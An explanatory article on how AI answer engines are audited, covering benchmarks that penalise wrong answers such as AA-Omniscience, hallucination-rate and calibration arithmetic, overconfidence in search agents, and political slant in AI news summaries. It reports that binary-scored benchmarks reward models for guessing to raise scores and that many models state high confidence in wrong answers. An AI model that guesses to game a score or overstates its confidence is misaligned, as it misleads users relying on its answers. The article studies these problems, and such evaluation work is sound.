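These errors needn't remain in the finished product. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Developers could teach a model to abstain during the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues think the standard tests discourage them from doing so. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular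 benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer with an invented fact.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that it explains how commercial models behave, since the paper has no experiment showing that models guess less after developers change a benchmark. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers some support. It reports that training a model with rewards only for right answers often makes it give more wrong answers on other kinds of question, and that adding a reward for accurate statements of confidence improved its calibration. But developers choose their own training rewards, so they could discourage guessing today and accept slightly lower scores on public leaderboards.

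### When an answer is worth the risk

The obvious remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If a model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score from answering is *q* − λ(1 − *q*). Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) > 0

*q*(1 + λ) > λ

*q* > λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold is zero, so guessing always improves the expected score. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

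Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, as some school exams with negative marking do. Without a stated threshold, 60% confidence doesn't determine whether a model should answer, because it should if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 but not if it is 9. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which looks like a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.)

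### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis built a benchmark with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out ambiguous ones. The researchers tested the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

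The models have no web search or other tools. They are instructed to give just the answer, and told that it is "better" to make clear they don't know than to get it wrong.

A judge model then sorts the replies into four groups. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. A hedged guess also counts as not attempted. If a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct, it gets neither credit nor a penalty.

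With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the three main measures are:

Accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones.

### Two models on 1,000 questions

Here are two invented models, neither of which gives any partially correct answers.

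| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 500 | 350 |
| Wrong | 300 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate | 300/500 = 60% | 50/650 = 7.7% |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right, A's 60% does not mean that 60% of its answers are wrong. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply its hallucination rate by the share it didn't get right:

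Share answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

For A, this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

People do confuse the hallucination rate with the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines it that way, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would then add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly (0.46 × 0.88).

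The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to abstain on. It now gets 650 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 300. It makes no more errors than before, but its hallucination rate has nearly doubled, from 7.7% to 14.3%.

B is ahead of A on the index because the index penalizes an error as much as it rewards a right answer. If the penalty is instead λ times the reward, A scores 500 − 300λ and B scores 350 − 50λ, so A wins whenever λ is below 0.6. A penalty that low might suit someone looking for ideas to check later. For drug doses, a λ of 9 would be more suitable, but both scores are then negative and it would be better to ask neither.

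### Results since November 2025

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus below comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the other published figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The share of wrong answers and every index score except the first are calculated from the formulas.

| November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Index |
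| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model but still gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 on accuracy but scored about ten points lower overall because it guessed more. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but didn't reliably guess less, which suggests that developers have to train for abstention separately.

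Scores rose quickly after that. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mostly because of its higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33 on the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer about 6%.

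In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that drop must have come from GPT-6 Astra declining questions that GPT-5.6 Sol would have guessed at.

The benchmark changed in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. It also renamed the index the "Net Score".

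The newest results are below. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and Net Score of 67 come from the firm's early December leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its hallucination rate is calculated from those two figures.

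| Late 2026 | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | At most 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | About 57% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | At most 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | At most 68% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | At most 66% |

The "at most" figures are inferred upper limits on accuracy. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the top three Net Scores, the lowest of which is 64, so no other model can score above 64. A model that rarely guesses loses few points to errors, so its accuracy limit is lower than that of a model that guesses often. The limits assume that the October rates still hold on the December leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra's true accuracy is probably not far below its limit, since Artificial Analysis ranked it second only to Fable 5.2.

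Fable 5.2 has the best overall score in the table but one of the worst hallucination rates. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 79 right and 12 wrong. Argon gets at most four wrong, but at least 13 fewer right. If Argon's accuracy is as high as it could be, Fable 5.2 is the better choice until the penalty for an error reaches about 1.2. Above that, Argon could be better, depending on its actual accuracy.

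A low rate on its own is even weaker evidence of a model's knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the December leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can presumably answer very few of the questions correctly. The rate also depends on effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort in October, perhaps because longer reasoning more often produces an answer that looks good enough to give.

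A model's score on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index can fall when it answers more questions correctly. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With 79 right answers, 12 wrong and nine other replies, Fable 5.2 gets about 10.04 points from the two parts together. If it correctly answered one question on which it now abstains, it would get 10.00, because the same 12 errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The Net Score doesn't have this problem, and would rise from 67 to 68.

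### How far this applies to answer engines

AA-Omniscience tests models without search, the defining feature of most answer engines. Search made GPT-5.6 Luna far more accurate in the test by Walters and colleagues, so a model that can search will often find the answer and have no need to guess. A hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong when it searches.

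The benchmark is still relevant to what a model does before and after a search. A model that overrates its memory may not search when it should, or may search for the wrong thing. In the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user plainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Jackson and colleagues argue for these reasons that knowledge and abstention matter even with search, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. If a search finds nothing useful, the model again has to either guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing in this case, just as it does without search.

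The questions are also unlike those most people ask. They are in English, drawn mostly from sources in English-speaking countries, and hard enough that only an expert should know the answer. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model's balance of knowledge and reliability may differ on easier or harder questions. They also acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour OpenAI's models. Overall scores can hide large differences between subjects. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health.

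An answer engine also has more ways to express doubt than a model that must give only the answer. It can say that two sources disagree, or give a likely date and link to the archive that would settle it. AA-Omniscience treats a hedged guess as an abstention, while NewsGuard counts a hedged falsehood as misinformation. Neither rule suits every case, because a hedge may accurately reflect the evidence or may only disguise a falsehood.

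A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0% and score zero on the index, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. No real model came close to this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model with half its answers right and half wrong would score 25 instead of zero. The model that always abstained would still score zero, but more models would beat it. With the best Net Score now at 67, this is a much smaller problem among leading models than it was at launch, but it is still a good reason to report accuracy alongside any hallucination rate.

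The vague instruction is a more serious weakness. Models are told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. One model may therefore answer whenever it's more likely right than wrong and another only when it's certain, and this difference in interpretation may account for part of the gap between 59% and 4%. Artificial Analysis could test this by running the same questions with stated confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and checking whether each model abstains more as the threshold rises.

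To test whether an answer engine guesses, an auditor could leave search on but control which pages the model sees, as Hu and colleagues did. The auditor could supply only pages that discuss the right subject without containing the answer, state the penalty for a mistake, and count how often the engine responds that it found no answer. Including some questions whose pages do contain the answer would identify engines that score well only because they refuse to answer.

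## Stated confidence compared with accuracy

An engine that guesses does less harm if it shows how unsure it is. To check whether its stated confidence is accurate, a tester asks the engine for a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer, grades the answers and groups them by stated confidence. The tester then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right.

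### Two measures of the gap

Suppose an engine gives 200 answers. It states 90% confidence in 100 of them, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 100, of which 55 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

= 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125

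The engine's stated confidence is therefore 12.5 percentage points away from its accuracy on average.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can be calculated without grouping the answers. Lower scores are better.

Answers at 90%: 0.70 × 0.1² + 0.30 × 0.9² = 0.25

Answers at 60%: 0.55 × 0.4² + 0.45 × 0.6² = 0.25

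An engine that assigned 50% confidence to every answer would also score 0.25, because the squared error would be 0.5², or 0.25, whether the answer was right or wrong. The first group's 30 confident errors account for nearly all of its score.

ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and its value depends on how the answers are grouped. If 80 of the answers at 60% confidence had been right, the two groups would each be 20 points off, in opposite directions. An auditor who put all 200 answers in one group would then find an average confidence of 75%, an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of zero. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the choice of groups can also change which method ranks first.

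### Calibrated but useless

The engine in the example got 125 of its 200 answers right, or 62.5%. If it had stated 62.5% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score would have improved to 0.234. But the stated confidence would not have helped a reader tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), detects this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one. Each of the four engines below gets 125 of 200 answers right.

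| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (70 of 100 right) and 60% (55 of 100 right) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 62.5% every time | 0 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 70% (70 of 100 right) and 55% (55 of 100 right) | 0 | 0.229 | 0.58 |
| 95% (95 of 100 right) and 30% (30 of 100 right) | 0 | 0.129 | 0.85 |

The third engine is the original one with its confidence scores corrected. A developer can make this correction to an existing engine by measuring accuracy at each confidence level on a set of test questions. It removes the calibration error but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the corrected scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the original scores did. Only the fourth engine's scores help a reader much in deciding which answers to check.

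The measures also diverge in real results. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with a Brier score of 0.103, but Gemini was more accurate (83% against 76%) and Claude had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than if it had stated 50% confidence every time.

### BrowseComp and the effect of searching

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. Each question was written by starting from a short answer, and is hard to search for but easy to mark. Agents must also state their confidence in each answer, which has made the benchmark a common starting point for calibration audits of search systems.

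Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, applied the method to 289 questions about Chinese subjects. One asks for a television drama based only on clues about its cast, such as the home town of the lead actress's husband. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that search increases calibration error and add that BrowseComp found the same.

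A higher ECE can come from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% with search, perhaps because poor search results overrode correct answers it would otherwise have given. If a system is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, DeepSeek-R1's average confidence also fell with search, from about 82% to about 73%, but by less than its accuracy. The comparison also mixes two products, since the researchers tested the version with search by hand through DeepSeek's app.

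Calibration varied widely among search products. OpenAI's Deep Research had a calibration error of only 9% and an accuracy of 42.9%, so its average confidence can't have been above 52%. The calibration error was 53% for Perplexity's research mode and 61% for Doubao's deep search.

The grading instructions, which Zhou and colleagues took from BrowseComp, may inflate some of these errors. The judge model must enter 100% whenever an answer has no confidence score, so an "I don't know" without a number could count as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

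In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether search makes a model more confident in its wrong answers. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer questions from memory, with a prompt to use a search tool, and after training to use the tool. They then compared its confidence only on questions it got wrong all three ways, so changes in accuracy couldn't affect the result.

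| Average confidence in wrong answers | From memory | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (search) | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics (running code) | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often fails visibly. That is plausible, but much of the rise in confidence with search came only after training, which rewarded right answers regardless of confidence. Training can't be the whole explanation either, since confidence fell after training with code. The result supports the idea that search can inflate confidence in wrong answers, but it comes from one model far smaller than those behind commercial answer engines.

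Better search usually improved calibration among larger models. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested models on 830 of the original BrowseComp questions. The models searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, using either a traditional keyword search or a stronger tool that matches text by meaning.

| | Accuracy, keyword search | Calibration error | Accuracy, stronger search | Calibration error |
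| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 13.5% | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 12.6% | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 51.6% | 28.7% | 44.1% |

With the stronger search, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as large. This difference was much larger than the effect of changing the search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* also suggests that longer reasoning improves calibration. That held for the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, whose calibration error fell from 36% to 28% between low and high reasoning effort, but the larger model's error stayed at about 41%.

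### Overconfident but useful

A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp questions with live web search. When the models stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, even the better one was right only 53% of the time, but when they stated less than 70%, almost every answer was wrong.

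Ou and colleagues used that ranking to decide when to try again. If a model's confidence fell below a threshold, the software restarted the search, up to ten times. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Taking the most common of ten answers reached only 47.5% and took far more computation. On the Chinese questions, though, DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well with either method.

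The prompt told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one, so they could express doubt only by giving a low confidence score. Many consumer products don't show a confidence score, so their users would see only the answer.

### Research agents in 2026

Newer search agents are more accurate, but some are still very overconfident on hard questions. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions that require searching Korean websites and allowed each model ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 45.7%, with a calibration error of 31.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 30.0% correctly but had a lower calibration error, 17.7%. The small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a calibration error of 56.6%.

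This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse calibrated than GPT-5, whose error was 9.1% on *BrowseComp-Plus*, because the questions, search tools and possibly the formulas differ. Difficulty alone can have a large effect. If GPT-5.5 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on the Korean questions was about 78%. The same average would have been slightly too low on the original BrowseComp, where its reported accuracy is 84.4%. If a model's confidence doesn't fall when questions get harder, its calibration error will vary from test to test.

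Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar split between accuracy and calibration in agents that search document folders instead of the web. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, from an archive of invented financial documents. With the whole archive to search, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equally accurate, at 78% and 79%, but used the confidence scale very differently:

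| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–59% | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
| 60–79% | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89% | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100% | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

ECE calculated from these groups is about 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all of Sol's answers fell in its top group, where its stated confidence averaged 98%, so that confidence gave readers almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

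Grading errors can make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence counts as a confident error if it is marked wrong. Sánchez's software compared answers with a list of accepted wordings and marked some correct ones wrong, such as "$8.4M" where the list had "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Under provisional corrected grading, that share fell to about 50%, so confident errors were still common.

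Long tasks add a difficulty, because confidence in the final answer has to cover every step that led to it. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is 25%. If both depend on the same fact, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 50%. If one succeeds only when the other fails, the chance is zero. Multiplying the confidence for each step can therefore give the wrong figure for the whole task, even when each step is perfectly calibrated.

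In experiments by Lin and colleagues on tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far. The Korean test gives some support for using such a simple signal, since GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Where a product displays its searches, an unusually long list may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

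Together, these tests don't show a steady improvement in search agents since 2025, though no one has repeated the same test on both generations. The evidence of progress is better for the underlying models. On *ConfidenceBench*, the Brier score of Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6, partly because the models became more accurate.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that rewarding accurate statements of confidence in training also helps. One simple scheme gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Xuan and colleagues point out that a right answer with 0% confidence then scores 0 (1 − 1), the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence (0 − 0), so a model could end up giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. They changed the scheme so that any right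 answer scores higher than any wrong one. In small search agents, training with confidence rewards reduced ECE by up to 68%, and the revised scheme kept accuracy close to that of agents trained for accuracy alone.

### What readers infer from the wording

Most people never see a confidence number, so they judge how reliable an answer is from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly this can mislead them. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025).

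The researchers measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia. They then showed 301 US residents questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each participant rated 40 answers.

| AUC | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
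| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was a fair guide to which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of this information. Readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates also had a much higher calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much.

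Some of that excess trust may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Readers used to more reliable answers would expect higher accuracy. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC depends on how readers ranked the answers, not on how high their estimates were.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' confidence rose as the model's wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence (for GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34). The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not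 sure". An answer engine that writes more than it needs to may therefore lead readers to trust its answers more than their accuracy justifies.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence happened to match, so no readers actually used such a system. Matching didn't improve readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. People using an answer engine can open a link or search again, so a justified "I am not sure" is more useful to them. But the models in the study were older and didn't search, and readers saw no citations, which might raise or lower their trust.

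### Ways to obtain a confidence

An auditor can get a measure of confidence in four ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | One answer, with a request for a number | Models favour high, round numbers |
| Word probabilities | Access to the probabilities the model gave its words | They partly measure the choice of wording |
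| Agreement between samples | Several answers to the same question | A consistent error looks certain |
| Hedging words | One ordinary answer | "Probably" has no fixed numerical value |

Word probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter or word. In a longer answer, the model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of either wording understates its confidence in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem in the trivia questions by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and recording the probability of "true". Differences in wording also complicate comparisons of repeated answers, so researchers usually group the answers by meaning before counting how many agree.

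Earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found that a model's word probabilities were more accurate than the confidence numbers it stated. Word probabilities may be less suitable for search agents, since the probability of the final words is a poor indicator of whether the agent chose the right page ten steps earlier. Lin and colleagues also note that training a model to be a helpful assistant can make its word probabilities less reliable.

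Outsiders can use a product's ordinary website or app for every method except word probabilities, which require a developer interface that returns them. Steyvers and colleagues could obtain the five most likely next words or word fragments from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but an auditor can't assume that a current product provides this data. Even if its developer interface does, the results may not apply to the public version.

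Asking for a confidence number takes little effort and seems to do little harm to the answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.5% on BrowseComp when Ou and colleagues asked for one, compared with an official score of 30.0%. But ordinary users don't get these numbers, and a product could give well-calibrated ones on request while still writing all its everyday answers in the same assured tone. To test the everyday answers, an auditor could copy the method of Steyvers and colleagues by collecting answers without asking for a number, having readers estimate how likely each is to be right, and calculating the ECE and AUC of those estimates.

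## Political slant and one-sided answers

An auditor can check calibration against the share of answers that prove right, but political slant has no equivalent standard, so the auditor has to choose one. Two 2026 studies of AI news summaries used different standards and seem to contradict each other. In one, the summaries were less slanted than the articles they came from. In the other, models given equal amounts of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news still produced slanted summaries.

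### Summaries of single articles

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features built into Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. They took political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in each browser, ran the default summary function and saved the result, for a total of 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

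OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then rated every article and summary on a five-point scale from very left to very right. The summary was less slanted than the article for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles had neutral summaries. Most summaries of slanted articles therefore kept the slant, but summaries rarely added slant to neutral articles.

The difference between left and right comes from Edge, which reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome (28% and 30%) and Comet (19% and 21%) treated the two sides about equally. None of the three was significantly less accurate for one side's outlets than for the other's.

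In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2's slant ratings matched human ratings only 80% of the time. Random rating errors probably explain only a minority of the apparent fall in slant from articles to summaries. Such errors can make slant seem to fall, because an article wrongly rated as slanted will often have a summary rated as neutral, but they should make slant seem to rise about as often. On average, about 1,650 slanted articles got less slanted summaries, while only about 440 neutral articles got slanted ones.

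Length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a short summary has less room for loaded adjectives and angry quotations. A summary written by a careful person might also score as more neutral than the article. Rating human summaries of the same articles would show how much of the effect comes from AI.

### Summaries of several articles

An answer engine usually combines several pages into one answer. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested this kind of summary with 13 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They grouped news articles by event and labelled each article with its publisher's political leaning, as rated by AllSides.

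Huang and colleagues gave the models equal proportions of left, centre and right articles in random order. They then used a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise political leaning, to estimate what share of the output was left, centre and right. They treated a third of each as unbiased.

| Share of output (%) | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased, by this standard | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
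| Average of the 13 models | 37.5 | 10.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (furthest right) | 25.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (furthest left) | 54.1 | 6.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (most centrist) | 26.6 | 22.3 | 51.1 |

Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text, and every model produced too little centrist text.

These results depend heavily on the classifier. If it rarely labels anything as centrist, it will find too little centrist text even in a perfect summary. The standard of a third assumes that the classifier would divide the source articles evenly. To check this, an auditor can run it on those articles and use the result as the baseline. Many sentences in a news report, such as the result of a vote, also have no political leaning, and none of the classifier's three labels fits them.

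The models are also smaller and older than those behind the leading answer engines. The test is better evidence that a model can write a slanted summary from balanced sources than that any current product leans right.

### Three reference points

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Suppose an article strongly praises a rise in the minimum wage, and its summary praises the rise mildly. Three different judgments of the summary would all be correct. It is less slanted than the article. It is completely one-sided by a standard of equal space for each side, because it leaves out the critics. And a judge who sees only the summary might call it slightly left of centre.

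The choice matters even within the browser study. GPT-5.2 also labelled each text's stance towards the two main US parties, and the researchers counted how often a summary was more neutral than the article it summarised.

| Stance of the article | Articles | More neutral summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Against Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| For Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
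| Against Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The browsers softened praise of Republicans at nearly twice the rate they softened criticism. But the sample had about five times as many critical articles as favourable ones, so they softened criticism in about 950 articles and praise in about 340. Coverage of Republicans therefore became less negative on average, even though the ratio of critical to favourable texts rose from about 5 to about 6.6, leaving out the few neutral articles whose summaries gained a stance. An auditor could honestly report that the summaries helped Republicans or that they hurt them, depending on the measure.

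After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the articles express each stance. If criticism tends to consist of reported events, such as a court ruling, while praise is mostly adjectives, a faithful summary would keep more of the criticism.

Equal space can also conflict with proportional space. If four of six retrieved articles lean left, an equal summary gives each side a third, while a proportional one gives the left two-thirds. Huang and colleagues measured both, along with three other kinds of fairness, and no model family did consistently well on all five. For an answer engine, the better choice depends on why four of the six articles lean left. The evidence may favour that side, or the search may have favoured its publishers.

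### A pull towards the centre

A third study, *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), found that models tend to label political text as centrist and to write centrist political text themselves, a pattern it calls "center-collapse".

They first asked nine models to classify 12,000 news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but classified only 48.0% correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. All the commercial models labelled too many articles as centrist.

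The models then summarised another 1,000 articles under four instructions, one to be faithful to the article and three to write from the left, centre or right. Gemini 3 Pro judged the leaning of each summary. The table gives the share of summaries whose leaning matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the article's own label.

| Match (%) | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
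| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |

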